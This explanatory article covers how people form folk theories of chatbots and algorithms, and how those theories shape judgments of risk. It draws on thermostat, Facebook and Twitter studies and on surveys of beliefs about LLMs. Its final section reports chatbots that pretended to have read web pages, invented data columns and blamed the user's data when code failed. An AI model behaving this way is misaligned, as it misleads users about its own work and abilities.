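# How people's folk theories of AI shape their judgments of risk and safety measures

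## Folk theories and the parts of a chatbot they describe

A folk theory is an informal, often incomplete explanation of how something works, which a person uses to predict what it will do and decide how to act. People have folk theories of illness, the economy and household machines, and many have formed them about artificial intelligence (AI) since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. A user might think that a chatbot looks up its answers in a store of web pages, that it learns from every conversation, or that it has aims of its own. Whether right or wrong, these theories matter for AI safety because people may act on them when deciding what to type into a chatbot, whether to heed a warning, or which limits on AI companies to support.

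Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, defined both words in "folk theory". An explanation is "folk" when a social group shares it and its members learned it from daily life or from one another. It is a "theory" when it uses abstractions that apply to many similar situations, allows predictions and guides behaviour. Kempton contrasted folk theories with the institutional theories that specialists learn from scientific literature and controlled experiments, and conceded that the word "theory" may suggest more coherence than people's ideas have. The psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, adds that people often use folk theories without ever having put them into words.

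A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, and a folk theory is the explanatory part of it. According to *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report of the US National Research Council from the late 1980s, the key feature of a mental model is that a person can "run" it, imagining an action to see what would follow. Office workers of that time could print a file without such a model by copying a nearly meaningless command from a note stuck to the screen, but the note was no help once the task changed or something broke. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in the workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, complain that their field often uses "mental model" and "folk theory" interchangeably. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies and found that some test how well people understand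 one particular system, while others examine lay theories about a whole class of systems. The results of these two kinds of study are hard to compare.

An attitude differs from a folk theory because it is a leaning for or against something. Two people can agree that a chatbot stores every conversation but disagree about whether that is convenient or sinister. Factual knowledge is different too, since someone may know which company makes which chatbot and have no idea how a chatbot produces replies. AI literacy is a standard that educators set. *Generative AI Literacy* (2025), for instance, offers guidelines to help schools and companies teach "efficient, ethical, and informed" use. A low score on a literacy test shows how far someone falls short of the standard, but not what they believe instead.

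### A cold evening and two thermostats

Kempton studied the home thermostat. He drew on interviews about energy with 30 Michigan households, eight further interviews with 12 people about warmth and thermostats, and two years of automatic hourly records from 26 New Jersey townhouses. He inferred from the interviews that people held two theories of how it works. In the feedback theory, the dial sets a target temperature, and the thermostat switches the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The furnace runs at the same rate whatever the setting. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap or a gas pedal, so a higher setting makes heat come out faster. Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct.

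Two people who come home to a cold house and want it at 68°F (20°C) may set the thermostat differently. Someone with the feedback theory sets the dial to 68 and waits, because a setting of 85 would only keep the furnace running longer. Someone with the valve theory turns the dial up to 85 to get more hot air quickly, then turns it down. "Bill", a well-educated man in his thirties whom Kempton quotes, described this routine and compared the dial to a gas pedal.

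Bill is wrong about how the furnace works, but he may well be comfortable sooner. When the air first reaches 68, someone who has just walked in still feels chilly because the walls, the furniture, and their own clothes and skin are cold. A period of warmer air makes up for this. Valve theorists routinely provide it by overshooting, which the feedback theory gives no reason to do. They also turn the dial up when the weather gets colder. Even if the thermostat holds a steady temperature, this helps in many houses because cold air leaks in and chills the outlying rooms.

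The feedback theory, which engineers favour, can lead people to waste fuel at night. One woman told Kempton that her husband refused to believe in turning the heat down overnight, because he thought reheating the house would take more fuel than holding it at 65 degrees. He had the feedback theory but no theory of heat loss. A cooler house loses less heat through its walls and roof all night, so the lower setting does save fuel. People who think of the dial as a valve easily get this right, because they assume that a lower setting uses less fuel. The valve theory has drawbacks too, chiefly that people adjust the dial a lot and waste some fuel when they forget to turn it back down. Still, Kempton feared that converting the public to the feedback theory might waste more energy than it saved.

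Kempton estimated, on thin evidence, that 25% to 50% of Americans held the valve theory. Two of his 12 informants held it in full and at least three more in part. In a Welsh study of 38 houses, 62% of residents thought that a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full. Among 43 students in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% said they would turn the thermostat past the temperature they wanted, depending on which questions they had just answered. Asking people for their theories can also create new ones. Bill worked out a partial feedback theory during his interview, to explain why his parents' furnace switched on and off at night, and had dropped it when Kempton spoke to him seven months later. "I didn't have the feedback theory until your questioning forced it upon me," he said.

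The evidence linking theory to behaviour is even weaker in this study. One New Jersey household changed its setting almost hourly, as a valve theorist might, but Kempton had no interviews with the people in those houses and acknowledged that a domestic quarrel over the temperature could produce the same pattern. Bill sometimes set the dial to its final temperature and put up with the cold because he thought that turning it up high was "sinful", so an observer on those evenings would have taken him for a feedback theorist.

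### What stands behind a chatbot's reply

A chatbot has more parts than a thermostat, which has one dial and one switch. A person can easily build a theory around one part of the chatbot and mistake that part for the whole.

The core of a chatbot is a large language model (LLM), a network of simple computing units in which each connection has a number called a weight. Developers first train it on text, often trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones before it, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). The error is the negative logarithm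 of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a confident wrong guess produces a large error. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the model should give "be" most of the probability when the preceding text is "To be or not to". *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the resulting base model as highly capable but hardly useful, since it continues text plausibly but cannot reliably follow an instruction.

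Developers therefore train it further, on example conversations and on people's ratings of its replies. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps before they answer. This training changes the same weights as before, so the assistant's manner, its readiness to answer and many of its refusals are stored there alongside its knowledge of French and chemistry. Ordinary use does not change the weights once training ends.

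Suppose someone asks a finished product whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. Many products, though not all, have the following parts. A separate filter may screen the question first and block it if it falls into a category that the company forbids. This question passes, and the product then assembles the context, which is all the text that the model receives for this reply: hidden instructions from the company, the conversation so far and the question itself. Perhaps the user mentioned the name of the tablets in March, and the product saved a note of it, which is called product memory. The note is stored in a database outside the model and affects the answer only if the software copies it into the context.

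The model uses the context to compute probabilities for the next token. Software picks a token and appends it to the context, and the cycle repeats. A strict setting always picks the most likely token, while a looser one allows more variety, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. Some of the tokens may form a command to search the web, in which case other software runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then draws on both a medical page fetched a second ago and what its weights retain about ibuprofen from training. Because of its further training, the assistant answers the question and probably suggests asking a pharmacist, whereas a base model might have continued with three more questions, as on a web forum. An output filter may check the text and withhold or replace it. Afterwards, the product may log the exchange and the company may use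 such logs to train a later model, but the exchange does not change the current model's weights.

The user sees all this as a paragraph of text. If the reply had been a refusal, the user could not have told whether it came from the model's weights or from a filter, and Lin notes that outsiders cannot see this boundary when the weights are not public. The surrounding parts can matter as much as the model. Lin cites a comparison in which GeneGPT, an early system that gave a language model access to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Someone who knew only how the model was trained would have had little basis for predicting that gap.

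### Experts hold folk theories too

Lin uses "folk" to describe the kind of explanation, not the speaker's sophistication. Lin also holds that one person can have both informal and technical accounts, and research outside AI supports this. *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* reviews experiments in which expert biologists, under time pressure, fell back on the intuition that plants are not alive, and physical scientists agreed, for example, that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe.

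Several popular theories of AI started with experts and writers who meant something narrower. The phrase "stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a broad critique of the scale of language models, the origin of their data and the harms of human-like synthetic text. "A blurry JPEG of the Web" was an analogy with data compression. According to Lin, such a phrase becomes a folk theory when people detach it from its argument and use it as a general description of the systems. Institutions also make broad claims about AI and minds. In their publishing policies, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science tell authors that generative AI cannot replicate "human creative and critical thinking".

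As with furnaces, a theory about chatbots doesn't have to be true to lead to a good decision, and a true theory can lead to a bad one. A user who wrongly thinks that every answer is copied from a web page may sensibly check each one against a second source, because web pages are often wrong. A programmer who correctly says that the model predicts tokens may conclude that it can't do much by itself, and so leave it running overnight with access to a company's accounts. Some false theories do lead to bad decisions, as one would expect. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues describe a user who believes that a coding assistant cannot read the files named in a .gitignore list, which tells version-control software what to leave out, and who may therefore send sensitive data to an outside company.

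### Lin's six misconceptions

In a perspective article, Lin proposes a taxonomy of mistaken beliefs about LLMs. The article presents no new data and does not measure how many people hold each belief. Lin counts a claim as a misconception if it conflates things that are separate in a deployed system and so invites a wrong inference. Lin also identifies something that each belief gets right.

| Belief | What is right in it | What it leaves out, according to Lin |
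| --- | --- | --- |
| LLMs are just autocomplete | Developers train base models to predict the next token | Further training and tools change what the system can do |
| LLMs give the average of the internet | Training fits the patterns of a vast body of text | The model learns a wide range of continuations; bland replies usually reflect product choices |
| LLMs just memorise their training data | Models do reproduce some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
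| LLMs remember everything about me, or nothing | Weights stay fixed, and products may store notes | Weights, context and product memory are separate |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Further training changes the weights that also hold knowledge and skills |
| LLMs think like humans, or understand nothing | Models perform many tasks competently | Competence at a task is not the same as agency |

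The first five entries rest mostly on how developers build these systems, and other researchers support Lin's most important point. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts tokens and cannot reason because its first training rewards next-token prediction. This inference ignores the later training and mistakes a system's training objective for a full description of the resulting system.

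The last entry is in dispute. Lin states that current systems have no human-like understanding, no unified beliefs or intentions and no consciousness, but also says that the framework does not settle whether LLMs genuinely understand or possess agency. These statements are consistent only if the first rules out just the human-like forms of understanding and agency. Keller and Eisenmann want to leave open the possibility of AI cognition, and think that arguments from the simplicity of the training objective misunderstand what optimisation can produce. On belief, the philosophers whom Millière and Buckner survey range from those who call it a category error to ask whether LLMs have beliefs to Cappelen and Dever, who argue that if a chatbot answers questions, as everyone says it does, it also has the beliefs and intentions that answering presupposes. Whether LLMs reason depends largely on the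 definition. If reasoning requires a subject who takes the premises to justify the conclusion, the case for LLMs is weak; if structured transitions between internal representations are enough, the evidence is increasingly favourable. Lin's position has the most support on consciousness, where Millière and Buckner see an emerging consensus that current LLMs are unlikely to have it. A user who says that a chatbot believes something is therefore taking a side in an open debate, whereas an engineer can correct a user who says that the weights change during a chat.

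### From cue to policy preference

If folk theories affect safety, they do so in several steps. A person encounters a cue, such as a chatbot that says "I", a notice about saved memories or a headline. The cue prompts or strengthens a belief about how the system works. The belief changes the person's judgment of how likely and how bad some harm would be. That judgment then changes their behaviour or their policy preferences, such as support for a ban. For instance, a chatbot might mention a user's holiday last week. The user might conclude that the model learns from everything people type, judge the privacy risk to be high, and so stop confiding in it or favour stricter data laws.

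Any of these steps can fail, and each needs its own evidence. Researchers can test whether cues change beliefs with a vignette experiment, in which randomly assigned groups read different descriptions of an AI system and then answer the same questions. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports experiments on two such beliefs, that a system acts on its own and that it can feel. A survey finding that people with a certain belief worry more is weaker evidence that the belief causes the worry, because people who are already frightened may adopt a theory that fits their fear.

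Much of the evidence about behaviour is people's own account of what they do. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, conclude from focus groups that folk theories shape the strategies users develop with chatbots, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, assume that mental models guide what users do. Both claims are plausible, but a focus group cannot show what the same people would have done with a different theory. Policy preferences are even less directly connected to folk theories, because they also depend on trust in government and in companies, so two people with the same picture of AI and the same fear of it can still want opposite laws.

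## How people form theories of algorithms they cannot inspect

Much of what researchers know about how a cue leads to a belief comes from studies of social media. Facebook, Instagram and similar sites use algorithms, the step-by-step rules that software follows, to decide which posts each user sees and in what order. The companies keep most of the details secret, so users have to guess how their feeds work, and they were doing so years before they had chatbots.

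A theory often starts when a person sees something unexpected on the screen. They look for a cause, perhaps borrowing one from something familiar, and compare it with what friends say or what they have read. Some try a small experiment. Then they revise the theory or keep it. Not everyone takes every step, and the order varies.

### Facebook users who did not know about the filter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They chose a non-random sample that roughly matched the US population in gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. The interviews ran from April to November 2013, according to Social Science Space. The researchers asked each person whether a public post by an imagined friend would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) did not know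 that Facebook left any posts out of their feeds. They assumed they missed posts because they scrolled too quickly or visited too seldom.

These 25 people had no theory of the algorithm, and some had attributed its effects to their friends instead. The researchers built an application, FeedVis, that listed every post by a person's friends in one column and the posts Facebook had shown that person in another. Fifteen people were very surprised by how long the first column was. Eleven discovered that they had misjudged friends whose posts Facebook had hidden. Seven had thought that these friends never posted, and a few had thought that the friends had left Facebook. One woman who had seen no posts from a friend had decided that they weren't very close.

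Of the 15 who knew about the filter, 12 had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others. Seven had reasoned that with so much material on Facebook, something must be filtering it. Only three had learned of it from other people or the news. Those who knew used Facebook 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 times for the others, and all of them had at some point adjusted their feed settings. The two groups did not differ noticeably in years of membership or number of friends. Eslami and colleagues conclude that people discover an algorithm by actively engaging with it. Awareness may also lead to engagement, since someone who already knows about a filter has more reason to adjust it.

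Many participants were annoyed at first, and nine thought that Facebook should not decide what they saw. The annoyance often faded when they looked at the missing posts, many of which were birthday wishes and other exchanges among their friends that did not concern them. When allowed to rearrange the results, they moved 43% of their friends to a different level of visibility but only 17% of the individual posts. By the end of the session, 21 of the 40 had come to appreciate the algorithm.

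Two to six months later, 30 of them answered a follow-up email. Twenty-one said they had begun to influence what Facebook showed them, for instance by sorting posts by date or being choosier about clicking "like". Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. The woman who had misread her friendship had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. The study had no control group and relied on self-reports. The changes people reported also included some that the email had given as examples, such as "liking" more posts and sorting by date.

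### From a surprise to a theory

For *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 at and around a Midwestern university about how Facebook, Twitter or Instagram decides who sees a post. Eighty-nine percent drew on what they had seen on the platform. Half combined this with outside information, such as news articles or conversations with friends.

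One participant described a brother who liked pictures of cats on Instagram but kept finding wrestling videos among them and had no idea why. The participant guessed that the brother had once "liked" a post featuring the wrestler John Cena. People often look for the cause in something they did themselves, which makes sense because their own clicks are among the few inputs they can see.

Others reason from something they know better. Seven of the Facebook users in Illinois helped run a page or group, and Facebook shows people who do this how many users each post has reached. They saw that some posts reached far more people than others and inferred that a similar filter applied to their personal posts. One of the 28 younger users reasoned that Instagram makes money from celebrities, so it must put their posts at the top.

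People can become certain of a hunch when someone else agrees with it. One participant had suspected since high school that "likes" and comments affected the Facebook feed, and became sure when a boyfriend said the same. He had read it in a Reddit post, whose author may well have been guessing too. Participants who relied only on sources outside the platform all scored below the group's average on a test of web skills, while those who relied only on the platform itself all scored above it. Both subgroups must be small, since there were only 28 participants.

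Some people then test the theory or at least act on it. A student who had recently come to the US from India was searching Instagram for a soccer tournament and noticed that the results seemed to depend on hashtags. The student began adding hashtags to photos meant for friends back home, got more attention from them, and concluded that hashtags were the main factor in who saw a post.

To find out how firmly people held their theories, the interviewers wrote each factor a participant had mentioned on a card and asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform worked. Then they gave out more cards with factors from earlier research. One participant tripled the number of factors in the arrangement. Another rejected every new card and said personal observation was more trustworthy. DeVito and colleagues judged 17 of the 28 theories to be malleable and eight to be rigid, and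 could not classify the other three. People with rigid theories had mostly built them from the platform and their own inferences, with little input from anyone else.

### Why trying it out rarely settles the matter

The student's hashtags may have worked, but the photos may also have improved, or more friends may have joined Instagram in the meantime. To separate these explanations, the student would have had to show the same photo to two similar groups of people at the same time, with hashtags for only one group. Ordinary users can't run that experiment, although a company can run it on its users.

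The algorithm may also change while someone is testing it, and platforms give users few signs when it does. In *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, DeVito (2021) followed 25 LGBTQ+ social media users for seven weeks in 2019, expecting that people who have to be careful about who sees what would pay closer attention. When DeVito asked them to list changes to algorithms, slightly under half of their answers were changes to visible features of the site. One participant, who was getting far fewer reactions to posts than five years earlier, suggested that Facebook had changed its algorithm or that friends were using the site less.

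The drop in reactions fits both explanations. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows why it can't decide between them. When someone observes D, the odds of theory A against theory B change by this factor:

P(D | A) / P(D | B)

The top of the ratio is the probability of seeing D if A is true, and the bottom is the probability of seeing D if B is true. If absent friends would reduce reactions about as much as a new algorithm would, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds hardly change. Facebook's data on how often the friends still logged in would help, but the user doesn't have them.

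Some tests seem to confirm a theory whether or not it is true. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research on Facebook users who blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby pictures. The pictures actually appeared so often because they were popular with other users. Blocking a new mother still removes her baby pictures, so the user sees what the false theory predicts.

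Chatbots add another difficulty because they can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a chatbot answers a certain kind of question well 60% of the time, whether or not the user says "please". Of the users who try it once each way, 24% (0.6 × 0.4) would get a good answer only with "please", and could easily conclude that politeness works. Another 24% would get a good answer only without it. To test reliably whether "please" helps, a user would need dozens of attempts, each in a new conversation so that earlier replies did not affect later ones. Even then, a product update partway through could distort the results.

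Users can seldom check their theories of an algorithm. Reddit is an exception, because one of its forums tells people whether the site has secretly hidden their posts. In *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023) found that 96.6% of 94,173 suspicions of secret hiding were false. Researchers usually can't check users' theories either, because they too lack access to the algorithm, as Hamilton, Karahalios and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Path to Understanding the Effects of Algorithm Awareness*. They can therefore say that a theory of a feed is vague or contradicts itself, but often not that it is wrong.

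A theory can still be useful. The student from India wanted friends back home to see photos of life in America, and they did. DeVito and colleagues call such a theory "good enough", and people who have one have little reason to keep testing it.

### A protest against an algorithm nobody had seen

In February 2016 many Twitter users formed a theory about an algorithm without having seen any of its output. BuzzFeed had reported that Twitter would use an algorithm to rank posts by relevance instead of showing them in chronological order, and users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. The report was largely wrong, and Twitter added only some small features for promoting relevant posts.

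DeVito, Gergle and Birnholtz (2017), in *Algorithms ruin everything*, collected 102,827 English-language tweets from the five days of the protest. Human coders classified 10,050 of them, and the researchers used these to train software that classified the rest. Of the hand-coded tweets, 68% were negative, fewer than 1% were positive, and only 2,321 (23%) expressed any theory of what the algorithm would do.

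| Theory | What people expected the algorithm to do | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic | Affect the timeline in some unspecified way | 778 |
| Opposition | Do away with the order of time | 713 |
| Comparison | Work just as another platform does | 113 |
| Popularity | Favour popular posts or accounts | 270 |
| Platform-directed | Show what Twitter wants people to see | 266 |
| Relevance | Pick what it calculates that the user wants to see | 181 |

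The first three, which the researchers call abstract theories, account for 69% of the total. Whether all of them count as theories depends on the definition. DeVito and colleagues include opinions about the likely consequences of a technology, so the tweet "Algorithms ruin everything" counts. Kempton required a folk theory to support predictions about many similar situations, and most of the 778 generic tweets would probably not meet that standard.

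People who named something specific they stood to lose, such as live updates on sport, also tended to have a more specific theory of the algorithm. The theory may have shaped the complaint, but the researchers acknowledge that the complaint may have come first. Someone who values Twitter for following events as they happen could settle on a theory in which the algorithm ruins that use. Studies that link beliefs about AI to fears about AI face the same uncertainty about which came first.

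### What changes with generative AI

Many of the Facebook users in 2013 did not know there was an algorithm, whereas most people who open ChatGPT know they are dealing with AI and have heard something about it. In the focus groups run by Li and colleagues, people built their theories of chatbots by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from using chatbots, and comparing them with familiar objects. Their theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, how it works, what characteristics it has, and what users can expect of it.

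Social media users already drew on direct use and analogy to form theories of algorithms. Technical vocabulary plays a larger part in theories of chatbots, and it can mislead because its words also have everyday meanings. Someone who thinks "machine learning" is like a pupil learning from every lesson could reasonably conclude that a chatbot learns from every conversation, although its weights stay fixed while people use it.

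People also readily liken a chatbot to a person. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes how quickly beliefs about language models form, because people talk to a chatbot through the same channel they use with one another, and a few natural-sounding replies can be enough. Facebook users had to notice that something was missing before they began theorising, whereas chatbot users see a fluent answer straight away and may conclude, before anything surprises them, that the chatbot understands the question.

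Chatbot users also develop their ideas with other people. *Discursively negotiating AI*, an analysis of posts in online communities, reports that users came to represent chatbots as a "creative partner" and a "technology of power", among other things. In 21 interviews about the wider systems around chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, Wang and colleagues found four mental models.

This research maps the range of theories, but it can't show what share of the public holds each one. It is also better evidence of what people believe than of how they came to believe it, because people in focus groups and interviews have to reconstruct that process from memory and may remember it as more orderly than it was. To watch theories form, researchers would have to follow new users from their first conversation onwards, much as DeVito followed social media users from week to week.

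### How the question affects the answer

When an interviewer asks people how Instagram picks posts, they will usually come up with an answer even if they have never thought about it, as Kempton's informant Bill did with his parents' furnace. Eslami, Karahalios and colleagues (2016) interviewed 40 Facebook users for *First I “like” it, then I hide it* and identified ten folk theories of the feed. Users who saw hints of how it worked quickly developed theories. DeVito and colleagues found nothing so detailed in the #RIPTwitter tweets. They suspect that an interview makes people reason about the algorithm on the spot, while a tweet reveals the vaguer theory they already hold. Tweets were also limited to 140 characters at the time, which left little room to describe a mechanism.

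Sanchez, Yun and colleagues list several methods besides interviews, including having people think aloud while they use a system, predict what it will do, draw it, or sort cards. In DeVito's seven-week study, participants drew how a post gets from them to the people who see it. One attributed the process to "internet magic". Another drew something close to a flowchart, in which posts that quickly gather "likes" go to the top of the feed and the others go to a niche audience. Drawing lets people show order and connection without adopting the researcher's vocabulary. But it favours theories that fit into boxes and arrows, and a sketch may be vague because the theory is vague or because the participant was in a hurry, so DeVito also went over the material with participants in interviews.

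Card sorting has the opposite weakness, because the researcher supplies some of the ideas. Interviewers in the 2018 study told participants that the extra cards had no special status and that they could leave them out. Even so, a participant who adds ten new factors may have changed their mind or taken the cards as a hint. The finding that most theories are malleable depends partly on which of these happened.

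Metaphors work well in large surveys because almost anyone can complete a comparison. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for Twitter and the Facebook feed from 3,375 people. In two further studies, with 1,547 and 1,597 people, they identified the underlying theories using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups answers which tend to go together. But a metaphor expresses an attitude as well as a belief. Someone who calls a feed a spy may think the company reads private messages, or may just dislike the company.

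Multiple-choice questions let researchers compare thousands of people and estimate how common a theory is. But the options can suggest theories to participants, and researchers will miss any theory they didn't think to list. If Eslami and colleagues had offered "Facebook's algorithm hid it" as a reason for missing Sarah's post, some of the 25 unaware participants might well have ticked it, and the researchers would have overestimated how many people knew about the filter.

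People are unreliable judges of how well they understand a system. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) had people rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets, write out step by step how these worked, and then rate themselves again. The second ratings were lower because trying to explain the devices showed people how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. One of the 28 social media users in the 2018 study similarly presented a theory as fact, then called it a guess when the interviewer challenged it.

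A survey item such as "I understand how AI works" measures confidence more than understanding, and that confidence may fade when the survey asks for an explanation. The order of questions also matters, because some people who are first asked how a chatbot works will then judge its danger by a theory they made up a minute earlier. Researchers can check for this by reversing the order for half the sample.

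## What people think a chatbot does when it answers

Many people think that a chatbot looks up its answers. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot does when it responds to a question. The institute released its dataset, and Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reports these results:

| What the chatbot does | Share of adults |
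| --- | --- |
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Leaves a person in the background to write the answer | 6% |

The pollsters weighted the sample to represent the country, and the margin of error is 3.2 percentage points. If everyone had guessed, each option would have got about 25%, so some of the 28% who chose prediction may have been guessing. But 45% chose the database, which is too many to be due to chance.

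Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing prediction and 44% the database. This is probably because a retrieved answer and a generated one look the same on the screen. About 30% of the sample used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never tried one. Use has since grown, and in early 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of US adults used chatbots, roughly one in four every day. If regular users have much the same theories as everyone else, wider use won't change those theories by itself.

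The survey also asked how AI systems learn to write. Thirty-nine percent said the systems read huge amounts of text, 33% that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Frequent users and college graduates did better on this question. About half (51%) knew that "hallucination" means the AI makes things up, while 21% thought it means the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions have overwhelmed it. The hallucination question partly tests vocabulary, since someone can know that chatbots invent facts without knowing the word for it.

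### Are the 45% wrong?

Mishra counts every answer except prediction as wrong, so 72% of adults answered incorrectly by that standard. This is fair for a language model on its own, which has no database of answers, but many chatbots could already search the web in August 2025. Someone who thinks such a chatbot looks up answers is right that it searches but wrong about the last step, in which the chatbot writes a new answer instead of fetching a finished one and can add errors of its own. The survey allowed only one choice, so people who knew that chatbots both search and predict could not report both.

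*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) counts a belief as a misconception only if the tool lacks the feature the user expects. In 2023, for instance, OpenAI let GPT-4 run Python code, at first only for paying subscribers who switched the feature on, so the belief that ChatGPT could run a program was true for some users and false for others. By that standard, nobody can tell whether the 45% held a misconception without knowing which chatbot each person had in mind.

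The approved answer, that a chatbot guesses the next word from learned patterns, is also incomplete. It comes close to "just autocomplete", the first misconception on Lin's list. Someone who chose that answer might then assume that chatbots can't look anything up.

Mishra worries that people who think a chatbot looks up answers in a database will trust those answers too much, because they assume the facts it retrieves have been verified. The survey Mishra reports didn't test this, and another poll suggests it isn't true of most of them. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that only 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, although 51% used AI for research. Even if all of that 21% believed in the database, they would be less than half of the 45% who do. This comparison is rough because the two polls had different samples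 and were seven months apart.

Using a chatbot as a search engine can also work well. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search. Whether people with different theories of chatbots learn more or less from them is a separate question.

### Magic, searching and prediction

In 2023 interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2024) asked 19 chatbot users, nearly all on ChatGPT, to draw what happened to their messages. Eight drew what the researchers call a super searcher. One said that ChatGPT breaks the message down, looks for keywords, searches a database and tries to combine what it finds. Another thought fixed rules matched keywords to databases, and a third assumed that people helped to produce the replies. The survey listed lookup, scripts and human writers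 as alternative answers, but these users combined them in one theory.

Six participants described a single trained model that produces each word in turn from the user's message and the words it has already produced. All six had technical backgrounds, but so did three participants who had different theories, so a technical background makes this theory more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

The remaining group of four saw ChatGPT as more or less magic, where a message goes in and an answer comes out. One of them used four different chatbots and was on ChatGPT every day, but said about how it works, "I never thought about that before." This is hardly a theory by Kempton's definition, because it predicts nothing.

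Students also seem to know more about what AI is for than about how it works. Ganguly, Garika and Johri (2026), in *Uncovering Students' Mental Models of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, collected concept maps (diagrams of linked ideas) from 64 undergraduates in a technology ethics course. The maps contained mostly names, tools and applications, with little about how AI works or when to avoid using it. But the students were asked to map their understanding of AI *use*, which encouraged that kind of content.

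Some people also apply the search theory to image generators. In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026), five creative workers thought that these tools search for online images and combine them, and another five thought that they retrieve results from an existing dataset. Image generators learn from existing images, but they generate a new picture instead of retrieving one.

### Errors, sources and blame

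Each theory implies something different about why an answer is wrong, where it came from and who is responsible.

| Theory | Why an answer is wrong | Where it came from | Who is to blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database | The entry is wrong or missing | A stored record | Whoever keeps the database |
| Super searcher | The pages are poor or the keywords were bad | Web pages that someone could check | The websites, or the user for the wording |
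| Script | Nobody wrote a reply for this question | The company's writers | The company |
| Human writer | Someone made a mistake | That person's knowledge | That person or their employer |
| Prediction | A plausible string of words happens to be false | Patterns from many texts, often with no single source | The developers, or a user who didn't check |
| Magic | No particular reason | Unknown | Nobody in particular |

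If a chatbot without web access recommends a journal article that doesn't exist, someone who thinks it retrieves answers from a database may spend an hour looking for the article, while someone who thinks it predicts text knows that a plausible title can be invented. The database theory also implies that the same question should always get the same answer. O'Brien and colleagues cite research on beginning programmers whose database-like theory could not explain why the same request produced a different program the second time.

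The table sets out what follows from each theory, but people don't always draw these conclusions, especially about blame. One of the creative workers who believed in searching and combining said of a disappointing picture, "It's all about the prompt", and added that the AI had tried its best. Yet O'Brien and colleagues also cite a study in which non-experts blamed the model's limits for failures caused by the wording of the prompt.

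Experience may affect how alarming an error seems. According to *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro found that people with a computer science background or long experience of language models treated a nonsensical reply as an error and carried on. Novices treated it as something the model had done of its own accord, and found it uncanny and frightening. Besides their theories, the two groups probably differed in other ways, such as how often they had seen a chatbot fail.

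### Programmers who expected too much

O'Brien and colleagues looked for mistaken expectations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot's settings are public, so the researchers knew it could not open web pages, run code, produce images or recall earlier sessions. Language models searched 11,429 conversations involving the programming language Python for likely cases, and a researcher reviewed every candidate. After the researchers removed duplicates and chats in other languages, 754 remained, and 450 of these contained at least one request that assumed an ability the chatbot lacked.

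In 221 conversations, the user expected the chatbot to access the web, for instance by reading the documentation behind a link. The user treated it as a calculator in 85 conversations, wanted it to run a program in 84, and wanted a picture, plot or other non-text output in 62. Four rarer expectations, such as that it would remember an earlier session, each appeared in fewer than ten conversations.

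The chatbot often failed to correct these expectations. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" found an explicit refusal in only 31% of the 450 conversations. The rate was 63% when users expected pictures or other non-text output but 25% when they expected web access, perhaps because a text-only chatbot can easily write as if it had read a page. In one case it listed "key points" from a linked page, but the page described a different method. In another, a user asked for a program to analyse weather data stored at a web address. The chatbot invented names for some of the columns, and when the program crashed, it told the user to check the data.

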